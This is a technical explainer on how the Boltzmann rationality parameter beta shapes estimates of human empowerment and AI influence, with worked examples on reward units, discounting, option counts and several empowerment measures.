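# How estimates of human empowerment and AI influence depend on the Boltzmann temperature

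## The Boltzmann model of a person and the quantities computed on it

Researchers who study how AI systems affect people often want to know how much control a person has over what happens and how much an AI influences what the person does. They often estimate both using a simulated person who knows what every option is worth and picks better options more often than worse ones, but makes random errors. A single number, the Boltzmann temperature, sets how random the errors are. Its inverse is the rationality parameter β (beta), whose value researchers often assume instead of measuring.

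That assumption can determine the result. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and an AI can make either one better than the other by one unit of value. If β is 0.1, the person picks the first option 52.5% of the time when the AI makes it better and 47.5% when the AI makes the other better, so the AI shifts the choice by 5 percentage points. If β is 5, with the same AI and the same tastes, the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%, a shift of nearly 99 points (own arithmetic).

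### The choice rule

The rule behind these figures, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to explain how robots can learn from people, is

P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / Σ exp(β × v(c′))

Here v(c) is the value of option c to the person (its average value, if the outcome depends on chance), and the sum runs over every available option. A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. The odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × value gap), so they depend only on β and the difference between the two options' values. With a gap of 1, the person picks the better option 2.7 times as often as the worse one at β = 1, and 20 times as often at β = 3.

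At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so the person picks uniformly at random. As β grows without bound, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If β is negative, the person favours worse options, and as β approaches negative infinity, they always choose the worst. Jeon and colleagues call such a person anti-rational. Temperature is 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choice. β is easier to work with than temperature, partly because purely random choice requires an infinite temperature.

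A menu makes the rule concrete. It has k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the person values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. The intended option contributes e^β to the sum in the formula. Each of the other k − 1 options contributes e^0, which is 1. The probability p of choosing the intended option is therefore

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

For a menu of four options this gives (own arithmetic):

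| β | Temperature | p, the intended option | Each unwanted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.870 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.980 | 0.007 |

At β = 1 the simulated person chooses the wanted option less than half the time, and at β = 3 about seven times in eight. These rates assume that the intended outcome is worth exactly 1 more than the others. If value were measured in other units, the same β would give different rates.

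### Where the rule comes from

The formula comes from statistical mechanics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a physical system is in a particular state, based on that state's energy. The system spreads over many states at high temperature and settles into the lowest-energy states at low temperature. In the model of a person, high value takes the place of low energy.

The same formula also follows from work on human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule is a case of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, and that it obeys "independence of irrelevant alternatives", meaning that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The rule does obey this principle, because those odds equal exp(β × value gap), which depends only on the two options being compared.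 *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mistakenly lists the principle among those that the rule violates.

A drawback of obeying the principle is that the formula counts each copy of an option as a separate option. Adding six copies of one unwanted dish to the four-option menu lowers the probability of the intended choice at β = 1 from 0.475 to 0.232 (own arithmetic). A real diner would probably treat the copies as one dish.

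AI researchers adopted the rule largely through *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to infer from a person's behaviour what reward (a numerical score for outcomes) they are pursuing. In the maximum-entropy version, the researcher chooses the most random probability distribution that fits certain facts about the observed behaviour, with randomness measured by entropy, in bits. This distribution has the Boltzmann form.

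Jeon and colleagues use the same principle to derive the rule from a person who settles for good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. They assume only that the person's choices are worth, on average, the best available value minus some shortfall ε. Many distributions fit this assumption. If a person's choices from the four-option menu are worth 0.475 on average, the person must pick the intended option 47.5% of the time, but the errors could all fall on one unwanted option or spread over the three. Maximum entropy spreads them evenly, at 17.5% each, which gives the β = 1 row of the table. Any other division would add an assumption about which mistakes the person makes.

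In the general case too, maximising entropy while holding the average value fixed gives probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the multiplier that enforces the fixed average. Each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. On the menu, ε is 1 − p, so β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.525 and β = 5 to a shortfall of 0.020.

Jeon and colleagues conclude from this that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is a little too strong. Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold. Someone content with anything worth at least 0.5, and facing options worth 1, 0.6 and 0, might take the first two equally often and never take the third. No value of β produces that pattern. The derivation does justify using the Boltzmann rule when all one knows about a person is their average shortfall.

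Cundy and Filan cite another justification, from Ortega and Braun, in which thinking uses energy. The person starts indifferent between the options and has limited energy for finding out which is best. The Boltzmann rule is then the best policy this person can follow, and β reflects how much energy is available.

The Boltzmann model is probably used as much for its convenience as for any derivation. The same formula covers many kinds of behaviour, as long as the researcher can specify the options the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who compares two robot paths, one who pushes a robot's arm aside, and one who switches the robot off when the alternative was to do nothing. It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF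 by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that RLHF usually uses one fixed β to represent the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes a β that changes with context.

The main objection to the Boltzmann model is that people do not err at random. Tan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring, and the misjudging of high and low probabilities, all of which push choices in a particular direction. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who considers taking a taxi or walking but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. An observer who applied the plain Boltzmann rule might conclude that this person enjoys riding in taxis. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out that a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to choose with exactly Boltzmann probabilities, so the model attributes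 no error to gaps in their knowledge. A simulation with a single β can represent a biased or ignorant person only as a noisier one.

### Policies, discounting and mutual information

On a menu the person chooses once. Most of the settings in this field run over many steps, and they need some further vocabulary.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every situation, or *state*. To turn the Boltzmann rule into a policy, one replaces the value of an option with the long-run value of an action, which is everything the person can expect to gain from that step onwards. *Discounting* makes later gains count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as 0.35. Discounting therefore shrinks the differences in value between distant rewards, so at the same β a person chooses among them more randomly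 than among near ones.

Long-run value depends on how the person will act later. Cundy and Filan describe two ways to model this. One can assume either that the person acts perfectly after the present step, or that the person keeps making Boltzmann errors and accounts for them when valuing each action. The choice can matter a good deal, so two studies that report the same β may model different behavior. For example, suppose the person first decides whether to sit down to the four-option menu or walk away with 0. At β = 1, sitting down is worth 1 to someone who expects to order perfectly and 0.475 to someone who expects to order with errors. The first person sits down 73% of the time and the second 62% (own arithmetic, with no discounting).

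*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a switch might have two positions, each of which lights a different lamp. If a person uses both positions equally often, the mutual information between position and lamp is 1 bit, because seeing the position tells an observer which lamp is lit. If faulty wiring lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the figure drops to 0.53 bits (own arithmetic). It drops to zero if the lamps light up regardless of the switch, or if the wiring is perfect but the person never moves the switch, because the observer then already knows which lamp is lit without seeing the position. Mutual information therefore depends on both what the person does and what the surroundings allow, and anyone who wants to measure control has to decide how to handle that dependence.

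### Control over outcomes and influence on choices

One solution is to leave the person's habits out. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the *controllability* of a person's surroundings, meaning the person's ability to affect the environment through actions. In its example, a robot operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four gives the person no more control than opening two usable doors that lead to different places.

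*Channel capacity* measures controllability as the most information a person's actions could carry about later states, over all ways of acting. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the term *empowerment* for this quantity in 2005. When each action has only one possible result, channel capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person can reach. The four-option menu therefore scores 2 bits for anyone choosing from it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) stresses that the policy which achieves the maximum is used to score a state, not to model what the person will do. Channel capacity therefore does not depend on β.

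Other researchers measure how much control a particular person exercises, errors included. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry about later states under the policy the person actually follows. Heitzig and Potham (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026) object that channel capacity ignores both people's goals and their limited rationality. They propose *goal-attainment power* instead, a score in bits for how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably, given a model of how that person acts. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, makes β an explicit part of that model. The AI assumes a value of β for the person, and this value may differ from state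 to state. Both effective empowerment and goal-attainment power can change when the person acts more or less noisily, even if the surroundings stay the same.

*AI influence* runs in the opposite direction, from the AI to the person. It measures how much the probabilities of the person's choices differ between two actions the AI could take, as in the 5-point and 99-point shifts of the two-option example. The closest established concept is agent-to-human empowerment, which Du and colleagues mention from earlier work on games in which an artificial agent supports a main player. Computing AI influence on a simulated person requires β or some substitute for it, because AI influence is a difference between choice probabilities.

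### Assistance without reward inference

Some of these measures are used as training targets for AI assistants as well as descriptions. An assistant usually watches a person, infers a goal or reward function, and acts to serve it. Du and colleagues explain how this goes wrong when people don't err in the way the assistant's model expects, or when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. In one of their simulations, the assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a person. When it misjudged where the person wanted to go, it sometimes pushed a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never detected its mistake.

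*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that people may act badly by their own standards, may not know their goals, and may change their minds. It also says that an assistant can do harm by optimising the wrong reward. Heitzig and Potham likewise hold that goals change and that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them.

*Assistance without reward inference* trains an assistant to increase a person's control over outcomes without estimating what the person wants. In an example from Du and colleagues, heavy objects block a hallway, and a robot can either carry the person to the far end or clear a path and let the person walk. This kind of assistant clears the path, which is useful wherever the person is heading.

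An assistant that doesn't infer what a person wants can still depend on a model of how well the person chooses. Heitzig and Potham need a model of the person's behaviour under every possible goal to compute any power score. The training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't need β, because it works from the actions the assistant observes. But the paper's theorem relating effective empowerment to the reward people obtain holds for a Boltzmann-rational person, and its bound contains β.

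## What a value of β means

A simulated person with β = 1 might choose almost perfectly or almost at random, depending on how the researcher measures reward, discounts the future, lists the options and calculates each option's value.

### Reward units

The odds between two options depend only on β times the difference in their values, so β is a quantity per unit of reward, and its meaning changes with the unit. Suppose a person chooses between two envelopes, one of which holds a dollar more than the other. If the researcher measures reward in dollars, the difference is 1, and at β = 1 the person takes the fuller envelope 73% of the time. If the researcher measures it in cents, the difference is 100, and the odds at β = 1 are e^100 to 1, so the person almost always takes the fuller envelope. The researcher would have to set β to 0.01 to get 73% again (own arithmetic).

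Economists call the Boltzmann rule the *logit* model. Train (2009), in *Logit*, splits the utility of each option into a part the researcher knows and a part treated as random. If the random parts follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution and the person takes the option with the highest total, the choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, writes the scale of the random part as σ, which makes β equal to 1/σ. The standard deviation of Gumbel noise is about 1.28σ, so at β = 1 the noise on each envelope has a standard deviation of about $1.28 if the simulation is in dollars, and about 1.28 cents if it is in cents.

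Utility has no natural unit, so we can't tell from a person's choices which description is right. As Betancourt shows, multiplying every utility and σ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who takes the better option 73% of the time may have a value gap of 1 and a β of 1, or a gap of 10 and a β of 0.1. If a second person takes it 88% of the time, their β × value gap is twice as large, but we can't tell from choices between these two options whether they are half as noisy or care twice as much.

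Researchers usually set the scale to 1 and let the estimated utilities absorb it. *Multinomial logit*, course slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that "not identifiable" is different from "not existing". As Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) explains, the scale differs between data sets, so estimated coefficients are not comparable across studies.

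In reward inference, a wrong β does little harm. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in the temperature. If an algorithm assumes β = 2 for a person whose β is 1, it infers value gaps half their true size but still ranks the outcomes correctly. A wrong β can distort estimates of AI influence, however, because the researcher supplies both the rewards and β and computes choice probabilities from their product. Halving β has the same effect as halving every reward, so varying β also varies how much the person is assumed to care about the outcomes.

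One solution is to fix the unit of value. Heitzig and Potham score every goal as 1 if the person reaches it and 0 if not, so before discounting, the value of an action is its probability of success. The values of two actions can then differ by at most 1, so the person can favor one over the other by odds of at most e^β. At β = 1 those odds are 2.7 to 1, even when one action guarantees success and the other guarantees failure. To choose correctly between those two actions 95% of the time, the person needs a β of about 2.9 (own arithmetic). The drawback of this convention is that the simulated person takes no more care over finding a lost child than a lost umbrella, unless β changes with the goal.

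### Discounting

When rewards arrive over many steps, the researcher must combine them into one value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the common definition, a discounted sum: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Another convention multiplies that sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards per step. Both conventions rank policies identically, so researchers who study perfect choosers can ignore the difference. It matters a lot for a Boltzmann-rational person, because at γ = 0.99 the two values differ by a factor of 100.

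Suppose one action brings an extra reward of 1 immediately and the future is otherwise the same. The summed returns differ by 1, so if β = 1 is applied to them, the person takes the better action 73% of the time. The normalised returns differ by 0.01, so if β = 1 is applied to them instead, the person takes it 50.25% of the time. If the extra reward comes at every step forever, the summed returns differ by 100 and the person is nearly certain to take the better action, while the normalised returns differ by 1 and the probability is 73% (own arithmetic).

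The conversions can also cancel. Counting cents instead of dollars multiplies the value gap by 100, and normalising at γ = 0.99 divides it by 100. The β of a simulation that does both therefore agrees with the β of one that sums dollars, and a reader who treated the two as equal without converting them would be right by coincidence.

Changing γ itself is harder to correct for. With summed returns, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of a permanent advantage of 1 per step from 10 to 100, but does not change the value of an immediate gain of 1. Adjusting β can't undo this, because β scales both values by the same factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* accordingly treats errors in the discount factor and errors in the temperature as separate problems.

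A published β shows how much the convention matters. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments (10 states, two actions, γ = 0.99) and measured how well an algorithm that knew the kind of irrationality could infer their rewards. With 30 observed steps, Boltzmann noise at β = 10 gave the third-best results and beat perfect rationality. Chan and colleagues add up discounted rewards without normalising, so an immediate reward difference of 1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the better action. Had they normalised, a person with the same β would pick the better action only 52.5% of the time for the same difference (own arithmetic).

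### The number of options

In the menu formula, p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1), doubling the number of unwanted options turns the last term into 2(k − 1). Dividing the top and bottom by 2 then gives the original formula with β − ln 2 in place of β. So doubling the wrong options has the same effect as lowering β by ln 2, or about 0.69. A person needs an ever higher β to remain equally reliable on a longer menu (own arithmetic):

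| Options on the menu | β needed to choose the intended one 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 6.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 16.1 |

The number of options in the last row is the number of different routes a person could take in ten moves with four directions at each. A model can have this many options when it applies the choice rule to whole trajectories, as Jeon and colleagues do, because every route is then an option. If one route is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a person who picks among whole routes needs a β of 16.1 to choose the best one 90% of the time. A person who chooses move by move, and values each move as if all later moves would be perfect, needs only 5.6 (own arithmetic).

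The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the options, because the rule counts identical options separately. With one option worth 1, one worth 0 and β = 1, the person picks the better one with probability 0.731. Splitting the worse option into two identical ones lowers this to 0.576 (own arithmetic).

Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. In Betancourt's telling, commuters choose between driving and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds an identical bus painted red. If half of the commuters drove at first, the logit model predicts that the share who drive falls to a third. That could be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats, but if only the paint differs, the red bus should take its passengers from the blue one.

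*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested the prediction on people. One group saw a grid with two equally short routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Of those who picked one of these routes, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. No choice of β can correct this error, because the prediction depends only on β times the difference in value between the left and right routes, and the first group's choices already fix that product.

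The study's alternative to the Boltzmann model, LESS, divides each option's weight by how many similar options there are, and predicted 47.5%. A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS one. But the second group had only 37 people, so the study can't show whether the extra routes had no effect or a modest one.

Simulated environments contain many such duplicates. Suppose a person on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor, one of the five actions leaves them where they are. In a corner, three do, because two of the moves run into walls. When all five actions are equally good, the simulated person therefore stays still 20% of the time in the open and 60% of the time in a corner, at every value of β (own arithmetic). A researcher could mistake this difference for a lack of control in corners. Merging actions that have identical results removes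 the effect, as does dividing each action's weight by its number of copies, which LESS does for exact duplicates.

### Which value goes into the exponent

The two ways of valuing an action in a task with several steps, which assume either perfect choices later or continued Boltzmann errors, give its *optimal value* and its *noisy value*. A third version, the *soft value*, adds a bonus for having options. If the options at a later step are worth v₁, v₂ and so on, the soft value of reaching that step is

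(1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × vᵢ)

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that this equals the noisy average plus the entropy of the person's choice (in nats) divided by β.

A two-step example separates the three. A person can either take home a meal worth 0.6 or go to a restaurant with the four-option menu, where one dish is worth 1 and the others 0. At β = 1, the restaurant's optimal value is 1 and its noisy value is 0.475. Its soft value is ln(e + 3), or 1.744, which is more than the best dish on the menu is worth. The probability of going to the restaurant is then as follows (own arithmetic):

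| β | Optimal value | Noisy value | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 49% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 47% | 76% |
| 3 | 77% | 69% | 79% |
| 5 | 88% | 87% | 88% |

At β = 1, the three models even disagree about which option the person prefers. With the noisy value, the person prefers the takeaway because they expect to order badly. At β = 5, the person seldom orders badly, so the choice of model makes little difference.

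The soft value gives the same result as choosing among complete plans. The person has five plans here, the takeaway and the four restaurant dishes. If they pick each plan with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), the restaurant plans have a total probability of 76% at β = 1. As β approaches 0, that total approaches 80%, because four of the five plans are at the restaurant. Jeon and colleagues state their rule for whole trajectories, which gives 76% in this example, and mention in a footnote a variant that uses optimal values, which gives 60%.

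Adding worthless dishes to the restaurant's menu lowers the noisy value but raises the soft value. With six more of them, at β = 1, the optimal value stays at 1, the noisy value falls to 0.232, and the soft value rises to 2.461. The person now goes to the restaurant 60% of the time under the optimal value, 41% under the noisy value and 87% under the soft value (own arithmetic). Pitis regards the fall in noisy value as a defect because he holds that having more options should never make an agent worse off. His axioms rule out the fall and lead to the soft value. But they are about how an agent ought to value its options, which he distinguishes from how people choose, so they don't rule out a real diner who dislikes long menus.

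The bonus can also grow implausibly large. Consider a room where no action earns any reward, but the person has four actions at every step, forever. With summed returns at γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the soft value of being in that room is about 139, all of it bonus. A person who follows this model would almost certainly choose the room over a single reward of 100 (own arithmetic). This is awkward for studies of empowerment, because the simulated person already prefers having options before anyone has measured their control.

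The soft value makes more sense under an interpretation from economics. Rawat and Rust explain that in dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the multi-step problem, the randomness comes from things the person knows and the researcher doesn't. The person makes no errors. A diner who orders one of the "worthless" dishes felt like eating it that evening, and six extra dishes give the diner six more chances to find something appealing. Up to a constant, the soft value is then the value the diner can expect to get from their favourite dish of the evening.

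Choice data from a single menu fit equally well whether the noise comes from errors or from tastes the researcher can't see, but the two explanations imply different degrees of control. If the noise consists of errors, a person with β = 1 gets the dish they want less than half the time. If it consists of hidden tastes, they get it every time, and the low β reflects only the researcher's ignorance of those tastes. Estimates of human empowerment that treat a low β as weak control therefore assume that the noise consists of errors, and papers that report them should state this assumption.

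Published work uses all of these values. Chan and colleagues use the noisy value. Heitzig and Potham do too, but their simulated person also assumes the worst about what the AI will do within its commitments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) has separate results for two models: Boltzmann-rational policies, which use the optimal value, and maximal-causal-entropy policies, which use the soft value.

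### Varying β and habit

Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the goal as well as the state, which gives the AI a reason to prefer states where people choose well. When a person's β varies, its average can badly misrepresent how well they choose. Suppose someone has β = 5 when rested and β = 0 when tired, and is tired half the time. They choose the intended dish from the four-option menu 98% of the time when rested and 25% when tired, or 62% overall. Their average β is 2.5, but a person with a constant β of 2.5 would choose the intended dish 80% of the time.

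A constant β of about 1.6 matches the 62%, but only at these stakes. If the intended dish were worth 2 instead of 1, the person with the constant β would choose it 88% of the time. The person who is sometimes tired would stay at 62%, because their tired choices are random whatever the stakes and their rested choices were already almost perfect (own arithmetic).

Heitzig and Potham also include habit in their model. With probability ν, the person follows a default policy, which may reflect routines or social norms. Otherwise they follow the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a person with β = 5 orders soup they don't want out of habit one time in five. They get the intended dish 78% of the time, as would someone with no habits and a β of 2.4. Raising β or the stakes can never take the first person above 80%, but it could take the second as close to 100% as one likes (own arithmetic). An AI that changes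 how much an option is worth would therefore have limited influence on the first person and almost unlimited influence on the second. A habit of ordering the intended dish would instead make the person look more rational.

### Comparing β across papers

Even the symbol needs checking. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, Betancourt uses σ for the inverse of what β means here, and Transport and Mobility Laboratory writes β as µ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calls β a temperature parameter. Once the symbol is clear, a reader can compare one paper's β with another's only if both authors state:

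- the units of reward, and how large the value gaps in the task are;
- the discount factor and the time horizon, and whether returns are sums or averages;
- the list of options, including any with identical results, and whether the person chooses single actions or whole trajectories;
- whether the rule exponentiates the optimal, noisy or soft value;
- whether β varies by state or goal, and how often the person acts from habit instead.

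It would also help to report what the simulated person does in one representative decision. For the running example, an author could write that β = 3, the intended dish is worth 1, the three other distinct dishes are worth 0, and a person making a single choice, without habit, has an 87% chance of ordering the intended dish. That percentage stays the same if another researcher switches to cents or normalises the returns and adjusts β to match.

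## How measured human empowerment changes with β

A simulated person with a higher β makes fewer mistakes. Whether that person also counts as more empowered depends on the measure. On the four-option menu, channel capacity ignores β, effective empowerment falls as β rises, and two other measures rise (own arithmetic, in bits):

| Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
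| Effective empowerment, one fixed goal | 2 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Information from goal to outcome | 0 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| Goal-attainment power | −2 | −0.15 | 1.60 | 1.94 |

These figures assume that the person always receives the dish they order and that nothing is discounted. In the second row, the person always wants the same dish. In the last two rows, they might want any of the four dishes, with all four equally likely in the third row.

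### Channel capacity

Channel capacity is

max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, I is mutual information, and p(a) can be any probability distribution over the actions. On the menu, ordering all four dishes equally often gives the largest mutual information, 2 bits.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that capacity covers an agent's potential actions, so the formula includes neither the person's real policy nor β. *Empowerment* (2013) describes empowerment as a combined measure of influence and perception, because it links actions to what the agent's own sensors later register. Under this version, two soups that a diner can't tell apart would count as one outcome.

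*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses an example to explain why the formula includes a maximum. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something different. If the agent acts at random, it almost never picks the different action, and the mutual information is close to zero. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximisation puts half the probability on that action. A person with β = 0 acts at random in the same way, so a measure based on the person's actual behaviour can miss an option they have.

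Capacity depends on the surroundings. If the kitchen sends out a random wrong dish one time in ten, the menu's capacity drops from 2 bits to 1.37 (own arithmetic). But a menu of a million dishes has a capacity of about 20 bits even for someone who would choose from it at random. Capacity is therefore suitable for comparing two buildings or two pieces of software, where the user's skill doesn't matter, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular person is in control of anything.

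Capacity also includes control over things that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven on-off toggles and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the person can flip toggles but can't reach any goal, and the capacity is 9 bits. Under another, the toggles are frozen but the person can reach any goal, and the capacity is 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised capacity would choose the first policy.

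### Effective empowerment

*Effective empowerment* replaces the best possible way of acting with the person's own policy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as

E[ Σ γ^t × I(action at step t; future state, given the current state) ]

The future state comes from a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely, and both the person and the assistant follow their actual policies. The menu example has only one decision, so the sum has one term, which is the mutual information between the order and the dish.

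*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the one-step version on-policy empowerment and splits it into two parts: the entropy of the next state, minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. The first part is large if the person brings about many different outcomes, and the second is small if their actions have predictable results. In the menu example, the second part is zero because the kitchen always serves what the person orders, so effective empowerment equals the entropy of their orders. At β = 0 they order all four dishes equally often, which gives 2 bits. At β = 5 they order the same dish 98% of the time, which gives 0.17 bits.

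So a person who always gets what they want has an effective empowerment of zero, the same as a person in a restaurant that serves one dish. A perfect chooser with a fixed goal never varies their actions, so those actions carry no information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues even call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities".

Effective empowerment can also rise with β. In the 100-action example, suppose the person wants the result that only one action brings. At β = 0 they almost never pick that action, and effective empowerment is 0.08 bits. As β rises they pick it more often, and effective empowerment climbs to its maximum of 1 bit at β = 4.6, where they pick it half the time, then falls to 0.2 bits at β = 8 (own arithmetic). The range of β a researcher sweeps therefore determines whether rationality appears to raise effective empowerment, as it does from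 0 to 4, or lower it, as it does from 5 to 8.

Effective empowerment can also be high and unaffected by β. Suppose a person has eight buttons, seven of which each flip a different toggle and one of which does nothing, and doesn't care about any of them. All eight have the same value, so a Boltzmann-rational person presses at random whatever their β. Over three presses, their effective empowerment is 9 bits, if one counts the effect of each press on the next state and doesn't discount (own arithmetic). If the model instead broke ties by having the person always press the same button, it would be zero.

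### How β divides the two bits

The second and third rows of the table always sum to 2 bits. The reason is an identity that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive from the chain rule for information. For a single choice it is

I(A; S′) = I(G; S′) + I(A; S′ given G)

where G is the person's goal. The left side is the information that actions carry about outcomes when the observer doesn't know the goal. The first term on the right is the information that the goal carries about the outcome, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *goal revelation*, because it is also what an observer could learn about the goal by watching. The last term is whatever influence remains once the goal is known. They call it goal-blind influence, and attribute it to randomness in how the person pursues the goal. (Over many steps the same identity holds for directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward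 from actions to later states.)

In the menu example, if the person is equally likely to want each dish, they order all four equally often at every β, because their errors are symmetrical too. The left side is therefore always 2 bits. The last term is the entropy of the order once the goal is known, which is the second row of the table. Goal revelation is the rest, so changing β only changes how the 2 bits are divided between these two terms. At β = 3, 1.24 bits come from what the person wanted and 0.76 bits come from their slips.

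Suppose a researcher estimates effective empowerment by pooling orders from many diners with different tastes, without recording what each diner wanted. The estimate will be 2 bits at every β from 0 to 5, because in the pooled data diners who always order their favourite look the same as diners who order at random. If the researcher instead follows one diner whose tastes don't change, the estimate falls as β rises, though either researcher could fairly claim to have measured effective empowerment.

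If some goals are more likely than others, the identity still holds, but the total changes with β. Suppose the person wants the soup 70% of the time and each of the other three dishes 10% of the time. The total is 2 bits at β = 0, 1.56 bits at β = 3, and 1.36 bits for a perfect chooser, who orders each dish as often as they want it (own arithmetic).

The split also assumes that the noise consists of errors. If it consists of hidden tastes, all 2 bits belong to the goal.

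Goal revelation doesn't measure whether the person gets what they want, although it seems a natural measure of control because it rises with β and ignores random actions. Suppose the kitchen has renumbered the menu without telling anyone, so that every order brings the next dish on the list. At β = 3, goal revelation is still 1.24 bits, because the dish still identifies the goal to anyone who knows about the renumbering, but the person gets the dish they wanted only 4% of the time (own arithmetic). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this is always possible, because relabelling which outcome goes with which goal leaves revelation unchanged and can reduce every chance of success to zero. In their two-goal example, revelation is 0.9 bits both for a person who succeeds 90% of the time and for one who never succeeds.

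An anti-rational person, whose β is hugely negative, never orders the dish they want and picks evenly among the other three. An observer can then rule out one of the four possible goals, so goal revelation is 0.42 bits (own arithmetic), even though this person succeeds less often than someone who chooses at random.

### Goal-attainment power

*Goal-attainment power* puts success into the definition. Heitzig and Potham start with the person's capability C(g) for each possible goal g, which is the discounted probability of reaching g if the person were pursuing it. If the current state already satisfies g, C(g) is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability one step later, and if the world reaches a final state without g, it is 0. Power is then

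log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with the sum running over all possible goals. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain, with no delay, has log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much the measure favors reliable outcomes. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, all four different. With ζ = 1, the first person's sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the second's is 4 × ½ = 2, so they are equally powerful. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is still 2, or 1 bit, but the second's is 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think the person with certain outcomes should score higher, which requires ζ > 1.

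They choose ζ = 2 because they think the scores for full control and pure chance should be equal and opposite. A person who controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k bits. If every outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, only ζ = 2 gives a score of −log₂ k. The table shows −2 at β = 0 because each goal has a one-in-four chance, although here the randomness comes from the person.

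In the menu example, each capability is p, the probability of choosing the intended dish, so power is log₂ k + ζ × log₂ p. As β grows, power approaches log₂ k. ζ multiplies the penalty for errors, so at β = 1 power is 0.93 bits with ζ = 1, −0.15 with ζ = 2 and −1.22 with ζ = 3 (own arithmetic). Two studies that model a person's behavior identically could therefore reach different conclusions about whether that person has any power if they use different values of ζ.

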